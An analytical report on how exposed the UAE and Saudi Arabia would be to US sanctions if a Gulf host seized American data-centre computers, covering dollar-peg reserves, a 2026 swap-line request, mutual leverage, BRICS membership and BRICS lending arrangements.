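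A freeze of reserves stops step 3, because the central bank can still take dirhams from the engineer's bank but has no dollars to give in return. Closing the bank's correspondent account would have a similar effect even if the central bank's own dollars were safe, because the central bank could not deliver them to the bank. A country with a floating currency can let the price fall until buyers appear, but a country with a peg has promised a fixed price, and any failure to honour it is immediately public.

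### A worked example

In January 2026 the UAE's central bank held 1,084.4 billion dirhams ($295 billion) in foreign assets. About $78 billion of this was in accounts and deposits at banks abroad and $202 billion was in foreign investments, according to the breakdown published by Zawya.

Comparing the UAE's reserves with its monetary base and its broad money shows how strong the peg normally is. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Statistical Bulletin February 2026* (2026) defines the monetary base as notes and coins, banks' balances at the central bank and the central bank bills that banks hold. The base stood at 900.8 billion dirhams, according to the January figures in Gulf Today. Reserves covered it 1.2 times, so the central bank could have bought back every dirham it had issued and still had dollars left. Reserves covered only a third of broad money, which includes customers' deposits at commercial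 banks and came to 3,301.5 billion dirhams. Saudi reserves covered roughly half of Saudi broad money in 2025, so the riyal is better defended than the dirham.

Deposits that customers can withdraw at once are the most likely to leave in a bank run. Emirati demand and savings deposits in dirhams came to 1,214 billion ($331 billion) in August 2025. If customers tried to convert a fifth of that into dollars, and the banks passed the whole demand to the central bank, it would face a demand for about $66 billion.

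- **No freeze.** The central bank pays out $66 billion. It can do so from its deposits abroad without selling a single bond, and it still has $229 billion. The monetary base shrinks by about 27%, interest rates jump, and the run probably stops.
- **90% of reserves frozen.** The central bank has about $30 billion that it can still spend. That is enough for 9% of those deposits, so it runs out before half of the customers in the queue have their dollars.

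The central bank could meet this run as long as the freeze stayed below about 78%. But the figure of a fifth is only an assumption, and news of a freeze would itself make people want to sell. A freeze of 17% would end full cover of the monetary base. The example also leaves out both the $95 billion or more that the banks owe in foreign currency and the foreign assets they could use themselves.

The war has already put some strain on this system. The UAE central bank's total assets fell from 1,130.5 billion dirhams in February, according to Trading Economics' *United Arab Emirates Central Bank Balance Sheet*, to 1,068 billion at the end of March, according to Reddy (2026), in *UAE financial system resilient enough to navigate global volatility*. That is a drop of about $17 billion, or about 5%, in the first month of fighting, when the country was under missile attack and its main oil route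 was closed. Some of the drop may reflect ordinary movements in government and bank deposits, and total assets were still 10% higher than a year earlier. By comparison, a US freeze could block access to most of the central bank's assets in a day.

A Gulf state could lose its dollar peg without economic collapse. After the freeze of 2022, the rouble was stronger by that summer than before the invasion, because Moscow restricted withdrawals and kept selling oil and gas. A Gulf host could try the same. But about nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners, many of whom work there to send money home, and Dubai's economy depends on money moving in and out freely. Exchange controls would hurt the UAE much more than they hurt Russia, and somewhat more than they would hurt Saudi Arabia, which has more citizens and is less of an offshore financial centre.

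### The dollar swap line of 2026

The UAE sought a dollar swap line from Washington during the war. It had apparently not obtained one by mid-June, and neither government seems to have announced one since.

The fullest account is To Vima's *U.A.E. Asks U.S. About a Wartime Financial Lifeline*, a Wall Street Journal report citing US officials. Khaled Mohamed Balama, the governor of the UAE's central bank, raised the idea of a financial lifeline in Washington in mid-April with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and with Treasury and Federal Reserve officials. The Emiratis called it a precaution and made no formal request. They warned that they might have to use yuan or other currencies for oil sales if they ran short of dollars.

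The public statements that followed do not quite match. On 21 April President Trump confirmed that a swap was under consideration, and the Emirati ambassador replied that the UAE had no shortage of dollars, according to The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says* (2026). The next day Bessent told senators that several Gulf and Asian allies had requested swap lines, without naming them. Saudi Arabia may have been among them, but no official has said so. On 4 May the UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said a line was "under discussion" and denied it was a bailout, according to Malay Mail's *UAE minister says currency swap line with US ‘under discussion’* (2026). He described it as a way into an elite group. Bove (2026), in *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool*, reported on 16 June that the two sides still had no deal.

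The UAE could in principle have got emergency dollars in three ways.

Through a swap line, the Federal Reserve can lend dollars to a foreign central bank and hold that bank's currency as security until it repays, as Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* explains. Use of these lines peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008. Only the central banks of Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and the euro area have permanent lines. The Fed's policy committee has to approve any addition, and US officials told the Journal that it was unlikely to approve one for the UAE.

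The Treasury can lend from its Exchange Stabilization Fund without asking Congress or the Fed, and in 2025 it used the fund to offer Argentina $20 billion. The fund's balance sheet is about $220 billion, but Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps (2026), in *What swap, Gulf?*, count only about $43 billion in readily usable securities and foreign currencies. If Argentina and Mexico drew their swap lines from the fund in full, less than $14 billion would be left, under 5% of what the UAE's central bank already owns.

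The third way needs no new agreement. A central bank that keeps US Treasury bonds at the New York Fed can borrow dollars against them through a standing facility. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, sees this as one reason to think the UAE had no financial need for a swap. He argues in OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) that the UAE wanted a public sign of American support while Iran was attacking it.

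Sobel is probably right about the motive, though the case is less clear than the ambassador made it sound. A state can own $2 trillion in assets and still be short of cash, since its funds hold buildings, private companies and long-term stakes. Enterprise makes roughly this argument. In April Abu Dhabi borrowed about $4 billion privately and paid a premium to get it fast, according to the Journal. The UAE was also a lender that month, giving Bahrain a five-year swap line of 20 billion dirhams, about $5.4 billion, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE and CBB Sign AED 20 billion AED/BHD Currency Swap Agreement* (2026).

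On either reading, the episode is evidence that the UAE depends on the United States. When the UAE wanted reassurance about its currency, its central bank governor went to Washington, although the country already belonged to BRICS and had a yuan swap line with China. A yuan line can't supply the dollars that step 3 of the peg requires. A dollar swap line would protect the UAE well in an Iranian attack, but all three American routes would close after a takeover. The Fed and the Treasury could refuse, and a freeze would lock up the bonds that the UAE would need to pledge at the New York Fed.

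Washington's attitude can also change fast. The Treasury discussed a lifeline in April, then moved in August to cut Banque Misr's Emirati branches off from the dollar. *Trump Admin Sends a Warning to Allies Funding Iran* (Bolt, 2026) presents that move as a warning to allies. *US treasury chief Bessent backs using US financial power* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September, "I can use the balance sheet of the US for foreign policy."

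### What Washington would lose

The United States also needs things from the Gulf, and some of those needs might lead a president to choose a narrow penalty over a broad one.

Before the war, about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and prices rose when the fighting closed it, according to Reuters' *UAE says it is discussing currency swap line with US*. Saudi Arabia normally produces about a tenth of the world's oil and the UAE about 4%. A host could threaten to withhold its exports, but it would lose that income just when it had lost its savings. The more likely danger for Washington is that its own sanctions would frighten buyers away from Gulf oil. When it sanctioned Russia's biggest banks in 2022, it issued a licence that let energy payments continue, and it would almost certainly do the same for Saudi Arabia. The licence would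 keep some money coming in to the host, on terms that Washington could change every few months.

The UAE can also offer more oil. In April 2026 it announced that it would leave OPEC, the exporters' cartel, whose production limits help keep prices up. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps think the swap offer may have been partly meant to encourage this.

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia has raised its own pledge to almost $1 trillion. Much of that money may never arrive, but MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, has already invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the state oil company plans to put tens of billions into US natural gas. A US blocking order could freeze shares that a Gulf fund already owns in an American laboratory, which gives Washington leverage over the host country. The host's leverage comes from the next funding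 round, since a laboratory would have to find the money elsewhere if the fund declined to invest.

A host could also dump its American assets. Bessent told senators that one purpose of swap lines is to prevent sales of US assets, according to Reuters' *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines* (2026). Foreign investors sold about $220 billion of Treasury bonds in March and April 2020, by Brookings' figures, and their sales added to strains that led the Fed to create its lending facility for foreign central banks. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together own about that much. They would have to sell before the takeover, though, because Washington would freeze the bonds afterwards, and sales on that scale would warn it that something was coming.

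American forces use Al Dhafra in the UAE and Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Losing either during a confrontation with Iran would be a serious but reparable loss for the United States, which moved its regional air command from Prince Sultan to Qatar in 2003. A host that ended American access would be taking a larger risk, since Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE before the April ceasefire.

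The UAE's help with sanctions may be harder to replace. Iranian companies do much of their foreign business through Dubai, and the American economic campaign against Iran may depend largely on Emirati cooperation, according to CBS News' *Why Dubai may be vital to the Trump administration's economic war* (2026). No other country can close the accounts those companies hold there. The UAE could withdraw this help quietly, and with little immediate harm to itself, by letting investigations stall. This is probably its strongest leverage against a moderate American response. It would have less leverage against a severe one, because Washington could respond to the delays by cutting off the Emirati banks themselves.

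Economists at the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, warn that foreign governments will hold fewer dollars if American support comes with political conditions, Bove reports. They were writing about swap lines, which the US grants as a favour. Freezing a rich partner's reserves over a data centre would alarm other governments far more, above all the Gulf's other dollar-pegged states, but they would move away from the dollar too slowly to help the country hosting the data centre.

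### How much of this depends on BRICS, the SCO and mBridge

If the UAE left BRICS, the SCO and mBridge, its oil would still be worth as much to American drivers, its money to American laboratories and its airfields to the Pentagon. Its hold over Iranian accounts in Dubai comes from trade with Iran and from Emirati banking law. Saudi Arabia, which has never taken up its BRICS seat, has at least as much leverage over oil as the UAE. BRICS and the SCO do not visibly add to either country's leverage, and closer security ties to China or Russia could make the airfields less useful to Washington.

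The war has also shown that political ties may offer little protection. The UAE had built diplomatic and financial links with Iran partly because it hoped they would keep it out of the region's conflicts. Iran attacked it anyway, and the Journal reports that the Emiratis have given up that idea, at least for now.

mBridge is a partial exception, because the threat to sell oil for yuan is only as good as the means of receiving and spending yuan. Washington does seem to care about this. When Bessent argued for more swap lines in April, the reasons included "countering the growth of problematic, alternative payment systems", as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role* (2026) reports. Bessent did not name mBridge, but it fits the description, and the UAE's part in it may have made American officials readier to discuss a swap. That gives mBridge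 some value in bargaining before any crisis, even if few payments pass over it. The UAE could still make much the same threat without it, since a Chinese refinery can pay for oil in yuan through an ordinary account at a Chinese bank.

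## BRICS membership: the UAE's seat and Saudi Arabia's unanswered invitation

The UAE is a member of BRICS, while Saudi Arabia has been invited but has not accepted. The difference would probably matter little in a confrontation with Washington, because BRICS members have promised one another almost nothing.

### What members owe one another

BRICS has no founding treaty, charter or permanent secretariat. Members take turns chairing it for a year, and the chair hosts the meetings and leads the drafting. The leaders record what they agree on in a political declaration, which creates no legal duties and carries no penalty for governments that ignore it. Some BRICS projects, such as the development bank, have their own treaties, which countries must join separately.

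BRICS has no mutual aid clause, which would commit each member to help another in a stated event. The closest thing is the word "solidarity", which the leaders list among the values of the "BRICS spirit" in the English text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). They had affirmed the same spirit a year earlier in BRICS's Rio declaration (2025). They did not explain in either declaration what solidarity would require of Brazil, for example, if the US Treasury froze the UAE's reserves.

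Consensus is on the same list, so any member can block a joint declaration, as The New Indian Express' *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration 2026, bridges Iran-UAE divide on West Asia* (2026) explains. When a government objects to a paragraph, the drafters can soften it, drop it or add a footnote recording the objection. If that fails, the chair publishes a statement in its own name that does not commit the other members.

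Any collective help for a Gulf host would need the consent of every BRICS member, including India, which wants American technology and investment, and Iran, which fired missiles at the UAE in 2026. Iran might welcome an Emirati break with Washington and vote for help, but the UAE could hardly count on that.

The rule limits only what BRICS members do together. China could lend the UAE money the day after a takeover without asking India or Iran, just as it could if BRICS did not exist. So a host should not count everything that individual members might do for it as a benefit of its BRICS seat.

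Russia has tried to attach at least one duty to membership. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in 2024 that countries joining BRICS should not take part in sanctions against other members unless the United Nations had authorised them. Even if every government honoured this, none would be obliged to support a sanctioned member financially, and private banks could still drop a sanctioned customer.

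### Why the UAE joined

At their Johannesburg summit in August 2023, the five BRICS countries invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE to join on 1 January 2024. The UAE accepted and joined on that date.

The UAE government gave broad reasons for joining. President Mohamed bin Zayed thanked the members and spoke of cooperation for the prosperity of all nations. Officials presented the decision as support for multilateralism and a natural step for a trading country that does a lot of business with China and India. They did not describe it as protection against sanctions, though a government that wanted such protection would have had good reason not to say so.

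BRICS membership lowers no tariffs, which weakens the trade argument for joining. The UAE's trade deal with India took effect in May 2022, well before the UAE joined BRICS in 2024. The UAE had also become a shareholder in the BRICS development bank in 2021, which did not require BRICS membership. Joining mainly gave it a seat at the group's meetings and a veto over the group's statements.

### Three years without a Saudi answer

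The Saudi record is a series of near-acceptances and corrections.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | BRICS leaders invite Saudi Arabia. Its foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, says the kingdom will study the details before deciding. |
| 2 January 2024 | Saudi state television reports that the kingdom has joined, then withdraws the report. |
| Mid-January 2024 | The Saudi commerce minister says in Davos that the kingdom has been invited but has not officially joined. |
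| 1 February 2024 | A Saudi official tells Reuters that the kingdom is still considering the invitation, a day after South Africa's foreign minister says it has accepted. |
| October 2024 | Prince Faisal attends the summit in Kazan, Russia, in the crown prince's place. Saudi Arabia describes itself as a country invited to join. |
| May 2025 | Reuters reports, citing people familiar with Saudi thinking, that Riyadh is putting off a decision to protect its relations with Washington. |
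| September 2026 | Reuters reports that the kingdom still has not formally accepted. |

Reuters' *The evolution of BRICS and its challenges today* (2026), a guide published as leaders gathered in New Delhi, lists ten BRICS members: the original five, the four that joined in 2024, and Indonesia, which joined in 2025.

Other counts include Saudi Arabia. The Associated Press counts eleven members in Saaliq and Hussain (2026), *BRICS leaders voice concern over Middle East, condemn unilateral sanctions*. Counts also differed during Brazil's year as chair. In June 2025, the members' parliaments listed ten countries, without Saudi Arabia, in the BRICS Parliamentary Forum's *Joint Declaration* (2025). A month later, D'Auria reported on the Brazilian presidency's website that the leaders of eleven countries had signed the Rio declaration.

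Whether Saudi Arabia is a member of BRICS has been unsettled for three years, which is good evidence that little depends on the answer. If members were entitled to money or protection, somebody would have had to decide whether Saudi Arabia qualified, just as a bank has to settle who its shareholders are. BRICS mostly issues statements, so the ambiguity does no harm and may even help, since the chair can claim a bigger membership while Riyadh tells Washington that it never joined.

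Saudi Arabia has neither accepted nor declined its invitation, although one country has declined and another has accepted late, both without any obvious penalty. Argentina received the same invitation, and its new president, Javier Milei, declined it by letter in December 2023. Indonesia joined in January 2025. According to Brazil, the leaders had approved Indonesia's candidacy in August 2023, but it preferred to wait until a new government had taken office.

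### Why Riyadh has not answered

The most common explanation for Saudi Arabia's unanswered invitation is fear of angering the United States, which Reuters' sources also cited in May 2025. When state television ran its report in January 2024, Saudi Arabia was negotiating a defence pact with the Biden administration. Joining a group that includes Russia and Iran could have lost it votes in the US Senate, which would have had to approve a treaty.

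The timing counts against a narrower version of this explanation, that President Trump's tariff threats deterred the Saudis. Trump first threatened BRICS with tariffs in November 2024, fifteen months after the invitation. The UAE's membership is a harder problem because it also counts against the broader version, that Saudi Arabia fears US punishment. The UAE depends on Washington in much the same ways as Saudi Arabia, yet it joined and now has better access to American chips. If fear of punishment was reasonable in 2023, the Emirati experience should have reduced it by now, but Riyadh has shown no sign of moving toward membership.

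Saudi Arabia may be leaving the invitation unanswered as a bargaining chip, so that Washington will reward it for staying out of BRICS, or at least worry that it might join. In November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, the two governments signed a defence agreement, and the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to Humain.

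There is little reason to believe that BRICS was part of that bargain, though a private understanding is possible. Neither government is known to have mentioned BRICS as a term of any agreement, and Riyadh did not decline the invitation afterwards, as might be expected if that had been its side of the deal. The kingdom's oil, money and airfields are enough to explain the American concessions. A Saudi threat to join would also be weak, since Washington reacted mildly when the UAE joined.

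A third explanation is that leaving the invitation unanswered is useful in itself, because it keeps the choice open with almost no downside. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the kingdom would gain 2 points from BRICS membership if its relations with Washington collapsed and lose 3 points if they stayed good, and that the chance of a collapse is 20%.

- **Join now.** The expected value is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2 points.
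- **Wait, and join only after a collapse.** The expected value is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points, because the kingdom never pays the 3-point cost.

Waiting is the better choice for Saudi Arabia as long as the invitation stays open and a late acceptance works as well as an early one. Indonesia's case supports the first assumption, although a member could object to admitting Saudi Arabia in the middle of a crisis. The second holds because BRICS has no benefits that build up over years of membership, so a latecomer misses little. Even if a late acceptance were worth nothing, joining now would make sense on these numbers only if the kingdom thought a collapse was more than 60% likely.

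Waiting looks even better for Saudi Arabia because it already benefits from BRICS without joining. Jambi (2026) reports in *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit* that Prince Faisal went to New Delhi in September 2026 to represent the crown prince. Although Saudi Arabia has never accepted its BRICS invitation, he addressed the summit on behalf of all six Gulf Cooperation Council states, including the UAE, which is a BRICS member. He said the six would reject any attack on their territories or vital interests, according to Arab News' *Saudi national security, resources ‘non-negotiable,’ Prince Faisal tells BRICS* (2026).

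The Saudi foreign minister also met ministers from India, Vietnam and Bahrain on the sidelines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi FM Meets Indian, Vietnamese, Bahraini Counterparts on Sidelines of BRICS* (2026). Bahrain isn't a member either. The summit seems to be open to most governments the host wants there, and they often come for the meetings around it.

The best of these explanations is that Saudi Arabia is keeping its choice open. This accounts for the long silence under two American presidents, the regular attendance and the corrections whenever somebody announced that the kingdom had joined. But it would fit almost any delay. It also depends on part of the first explanation, because without some risk of American displeasure the kingdom would have no reason to wait. The war has since added a plainer reason, since accepting in 2026 would have put the kingdom in the same group as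 Iran while Iran and its Yemeni allies, the Houthis, were attacking the Gulf.

Saudi Arabia's open invitation to join BRICS does not insure it against US sanctions. The invitation is only as valuable as membership itself, and BRICS members have no particular obligations to one another.

### A war between two members

The US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 put Iran and the UAE, both BRICS members, on opposite sides of a war. Officials at deputy foreign minister level met in New Delhi on 24 April to discuss it, but failed to agree on a text after the two countries clashed.

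Foreign ministers tried again on 14 and 15 May. The Wire (2026), an Indian news site, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The UAE wanted the ministers to condemn Iran, while Iran wanted them to blame the United States and Israel for starting the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the UAE of providing bases, airspace and facilities for the campaign. The UAE's representative, minister of state Khalifa Shaheen Al Marar, reportedly replied that Iran was the aggressor.

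With no joint statement possible, India published BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). In the paragraph on the Middle East, India acknowledged "differing views among some members" and listed general principles such as diplomacy, respect for sovereignty and the protection of civilians, but did not name any of the countries fighting. Footnotes to two other paragraphs, on Palestine and on Red Sea shipping, record the reservations of an unnamed member, which The Wire's sources identified as Iran.

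Araghchi blamed the UAE for blocking the statement. The seat gave the UAE a modest benefit, because it could stop BRICS from siding with Iran, while Saudi Arabia, without a seat, had no formal right to block anything. That power would not help against the United States, which can freeze an account without the consent of anyone in BRICS.

The deadlock was less unusual than some coverage suggested. A year earlier, before the war, the foreign ministers had also ended their meeting with only a *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025), because Egypt and Ethiopia objected to endorsing South Africa for a larger role on the UN Security Council. Members who could not agree on a hypothetical UN seat could easily disagree over whether to help a rich Gulf monarchy that had seized American computers.

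India's next move was more encouraging for the UAE. On the day the ministers' meeting ended, Prime Minister Narendra Modi flew to Abu Dhabi, condemned the attacks on the UAE without naming Iran, and signed agreements on a defence partnership, cooking gas and oil reserves. The UAE got more from India in that one afternoon than in two days of BRICS talks. But the UAE was on good terms with Washington, and India would have had to think much harder about signing those agreements with a country under American sanctions.

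The war alone is an unfair test of BRICS solidarity. A war between two members is about the hardest case, because helping one means abandoning the other. After a takeover, the dispute would be between a member and an outsider, so no BRICS government would have to choose between fellow members. Sanctions are also the subject on which the members agree most readily. The ministers who could not agree about the war had no trouble condemning economic and secondary sanctions that lacked UN approval.

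### What the leaders agreed in September

BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, as the United States and Iran resumed strikes after a lull in August. They adopted a joint declaration on the first day, which Reuters called a significant breakthrough (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026, *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions*).

The UAE sent Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. *Sheikh Khaled to lead UAE delegation at Brics summit in New Delhi* (The National, 2026) announced this beforehand, and *Khaled bin Mohamed concludes India visit after representing UAE President at BRICS* (Ata, 2026) confirms that he attended for the president, his father. The New Indian Express confuses the two men. The president himself went to Kazan in 2024. Neither Gulf state sent its most powerful figure to the New Delhi summit with Presidents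 Putin, Xi and Pezeshkian, though the UAE president's absence may mean little, since crown princes often stand in for rulers.

Three paragraphs in Xinhua's full Chinese text of the declaration show how the leaders reached agreement and what a sanctioned host could expect from them.

In paragraph 28, on the Middle East, the leaders expressed deep concern, recalled their "respective national positions" and called for restraint. India had used nearly the same wording in May. This time Iran and the UAE accepted it, although it did not settle their dispute. In a separate paragraph the leaders objected to attacks on peaceful nuclear sites but did not name the attackers, even though Iran, a member, was under American bombardment. The Associated Press took the objection as indirect criticism of the United States and Israel.

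Paragraph 22 matters most for a Gulf host. The leaders condemned unilateral coercive measures that breach international law, called for an end to them, and restated their opposition to sanctions the Security Council has not authorized. They named no country, but they specifically mentioned secondary sanctions, the threat of which would frighten banks in Seoul or Mumbai away from Emirati customers. IANS's *BRICS slams unilateral tariffs, backs WTO rule-based global trade* (2026) quotes the English version of the paragraph, which focuses on the harm such sanctions do to poor people's health and food supply.

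US sanctions over a takeover would almost certainly fall under this wording. Washington could get UN authority for them only if China and Russia chose not to use their vetoes. The host could therefore quote paragraph 22 on the first day. American lawyers could reply that the sanctions were lawful countermeasures. International law lets an injured state respond proportionately to another state's unlawful act, and seizing foreign property without compensation can be unlawful. The other members could use the same argument if they wanted an excuse to stay out.

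The paragraph does not commit the leaders to any action, such as keeping accounts open for a sanctioned member, ignoring American secondary sanctions or covering anyone's losses. This is probably why the wording is so easy to agree on. BRICS (2024) had already objected to "unlawful unilateral coercive measures, including illegal sanctions" in its Kazan declaration, and members continued to decide for themselves whose business to accept.

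Paragraph 27, on Cuba, is the closest available model of what a host might get from BRICS. Cuba became a BRICS partner, a status below membership, in January 2025. The leaders expressed deep concern about the tightening blockade of the island and the damage to its economy and energy supply. They called for an end to the economic, commercial and financial measures against it, in line with a UN General Assembly resolution. Again, they did not name the country responsible. A paragraph like this gives a sanctioned government something to show its public and cite at the UN, but it provides no material help.

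Members disagree about whether BRICS should become a stronger bloc. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called at the summit for more trade in members' own currencies, and his government wants arrangements that would shield members from economic pressure. Modi told the same summit that "BRICS is not against anyone," according to Saaliq and Hussain. India could accept general language about sanctions, but a plan to rescue a member from specific American sanctions would be very hard to reconcile with Modi's description.

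When the US Treasury acted against Banque Misr's branches in August, the Emirati regulator quickly followed. A few weeks later, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi joined in condemning secondary sanctions. The two positions were formally consistent, because the regulator was enforcing the UAE's own money-laundering rules. But its action helped Washington cut off Iran, a fellow BRICS member, and no BRICS rule prevented it. After a takeover, a bank regulator in India, Brazil or South Africa could treat the UAE the same way.

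### What membership has cost

The most visible drawback of membership has been repeated threats from President Trump. In November 2024, as president-elect, he threatened BRICS countries with 100% tariffs unless they promised not to create a common currency or back any other replacement for the dollar. In July 2025, during the summit in Rio, he announced an additional 10% tariff on any country that aligned itself with what he called the group's anti-American policies. *BRICS warns tariffs are becoming means of coercion* (The Wire, 2025) reports that he was still threatening BRICS countries that September, when their foreign ministers met in New York and complained of tariffs used as a "means of coercion".

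Washington does not appear to have applied any of these BRICS tariffs to the UAE. Emirati goods faced the general 10% rate that Trump had set in April 2025, as did goods from Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, none of which had a BRICS seat. Emirati aluminium faced much higher duties, but those applied to nearly every exporter.

Brazil and India, also BRICS members, faced higher tariffs than the UAE, at up to 50% from August 2025. The Trump administration cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's case and purchases of Russian oil in India's. BRICS membership may have made Trump more willing to punish them, but if it had been the main reason, the UAE should have faced similarly high tariffs.

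Even a BRICS surcharge would have cost the UAE little. The United States bought about $7.5 billion of Emirati goods in 2024, so an extra 10% tariff would have come to at most $750 million a year, with American importers bearing part of it. That is about 0.25% of the UAE central bank's foreign assets. Tariffs hurt countries that sell a lot to the United States, and the UAE sells most of its oil in Asia.

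The threat also lost its quickest legal basis when the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in February 2026. Other trade laws are slower or more limited. One requires an investigation of the target country's trade practices first, and another allows tariffs of at most 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Both are poorly suited to punishing a group of countries for a summit declaration.

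Outside trade, it is hard to find any penalty for BRICS membership. To get American chips, the UAE had to reduce its AI ties with China, but it did not have to leave BRICS. American officials seem to tolerate membership but not working links to Chinese technology companies.

This tolerance helps the UAE's diplomacy, but it also suggests that the seat offers little protection. Washington probably hasn't penalized the UAE more for its membership because it doesn't expect the seat to weaken American sanctions. Trump reserved his largest threat, the 100% tariff, for a replacement for the dollar. If BRICS built a way for members to pay one another that American sanctions could not reach, membership might become much more valuable to the UAE but also bring much heavier American penalties.

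## BRICS lending and payment plans

BRICS leaders agreed in 2010 to study trade in their own currencies, but sixteen years later they have not built a system for it. The group does have a development bank and an agreement among five central banks to lend to one another in a crisis. Both work largely in dollars, so they are exposed to the same US sanctions a Gulf host would be trying to escape.

### The New Development Bank

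The Shanghai-based New Development Bank (NDB) lends for projects such as railways, water supply and clean energy. By September 2026 it had approved 139 projects worth nearly $43 billion, according to Reuters' *The evolution of BRICS and its challenges today*. That averages about $4 billion a year across all its borrowers since the bank opened in 2015, and it usually pays out the money well after approving a project.

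The UAE subscribed $556 million to the New Development Bank when it joined in 2021, about 1% of the bank's capital. Each of the five founders subscribed $10 billion. Members pay in a fifth of their subscription and promise the rest in case the bank cannot meet its debts, so the UAE's cash contribution is about $111 million. The stake gives the UAE a vote but does not guarantee it a loan. Saudi Arabia discussed joining in 2023 but does not appear to have done so.

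Infrastructure lending is slow, but the NDB has lent quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it lent members money to cope with the coronavirus, typically $1 billion at a time, and it approved India's first loan seven weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. These loans are the nearest thing to a precedent for emergency help to a Gulf host, although the US government had no objection to them.

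#### Why a bank in Shanghai follows US sanctions

The NDB raises most of the money it lends by selling bonds. If it wants to borrow $1 billion for five years, for example, large international banks, some of them American, find investors, who pay into a dollar account that the NDB holds at a commercial bank. The NDB lends the money at a slightly higher rate than it pays the investors. When the bonds fall due, it normally repays them by selling new ones, so it continually needs banks and investors like these.

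If the NDB lent dollars to a blocked Emirati ministry, any American bank handling the payment would have to freeze it. A yuan loan would bypass American banks, but the NDB would risk secondary sanctions, and American banks would be unwilling to sell its next dollar bond. That would raise borrowing costs for India, Brazil and South Africa, which are among the bank's main customers and sit on its board. They would have good reason to vote against the loan even if they sympathised with the UAE.

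Dollars probably account for about half of the bank's borrowing, or somewhat more. Its strategy for 2022 to 2026 aimed to make 30% of its loans in members' own currencies, which left most of the rest in dollars. It has also sold large yuan bonds in China, so dollars probably make up a smaller share of its borrowing than of its lending.

Russia's case shows how the NDB treats a member under sanctions. On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion of Ukraine, the bank put new transactions in Russia on hold, even though Russia was a founder and held almost a fifth of the shares, as many as China. Despite the suspension, the rating agency Fitch downgraded the bank that year over its Russian connection, and the bank did not return to the dollar bond market with a large sale until April 2023. In July 2023 its president, Dilma Rousseff, said it was not considering new projects in Russia and complied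 with the restrictions in force in international capital markets.

No end to the suspension seems to have been announced since. TASS's *BRICS foreign ministers support expansion of membership in New Development Bank* (2026) reports that Russia nevertheless chaired the bank's board of governors in 2026 and hosted the bank's annual meeting in Moscow on 14 and 15 May. Chairing the board apparently does not guarantee a country access to new loans.

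The Russian case is an imperfect guide because the EU, Britain and Japan had also sanctioned Russia, whereas the United States might act alone after a takeover. The NDB could then look for more of its money in Europe. But it would still have dollar bonds to refinance, and it would be taking the risk for a shareholder with 1% after declining to take it for Russia, which has almost 20%. Yuan funding is not an obvious alternative either, since the bank could have raised yuan in China for Russian projects and there is no sign that it did.

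Russia has responded by proposing a separate New Investment Platform. In the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), BRICS leaders welcomed discussions of the "concept" and asked finance ministries and central banks to keep working towards a consensus. They went further on a scheme to guarantee investments in members' infrastructure, which they agreed to start as a pilot. But the pilot would operate inside the NDB without additional capital, so it would share the bank's weakness. A guarantee also helps a borrower only if somebody else is willing to lend.

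### The Contingent Reserve Arrangement

On paper, the Contingent Reserve Arrangement (CRA) is much closer to what a sanctioned host would need. Under a treaty that the five original members signed in 2014, a member short of foreign currency can borrow dollars from the others' central banks through swap lines. The lines total $100 billion, and each central bank keeps its share in its own reserves until another member asks for it. IMPRI, an Indian research institute, calls the arrangement mostly dormant, and no member is known to have borrowed from it.

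China promised $41 billion, Brazil, Russia and India $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. China can borrow up to half of what it promised, South Africa up to twice, and the other three up to the full amount. Without an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, a member can draw only 30% of its limit, which is $5.4 billion for India.

The other 70% depends on the IMF, where the United States has about a sixth of the votes, by far the largest share. Washington alone cannot veto an ordinary IMF loan, but with European and Japanese support it could probably block one to a country that had just seized American property. BRICS leaders have not tried to replace the IMF in this role. In Xinhua's Chinese text of the New Delhi declaration, they call for a strong global financial safety net with the IMF at its centre.

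The UAE appears to have no claim on the CRA, because joining BRICS does not bring a country into it. In Rio, the leaders said they were "committed to onboarding" interested new members voluntarily and according to each country's circumstances. News On AIR (2026) reports that their foreign ministers repeated this commitment almost word for word in May 2026. The repetition suggests that little had happened in the ten months between. Neither text names the countries that want to join.

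The treaty provides for loans in dollars, so even if the UAE joined before a takeover, a loan to its central bank would fail if the bank were blocked, as any other dollar payment to it would. The members may fix this. By July 2025 their experts had agreed on a proposed revision of the treaty that would allow other "eligible payment currencies". If the yuan were one of them, a host could in principle borrow yuan, which Washington could not intercept in New York.

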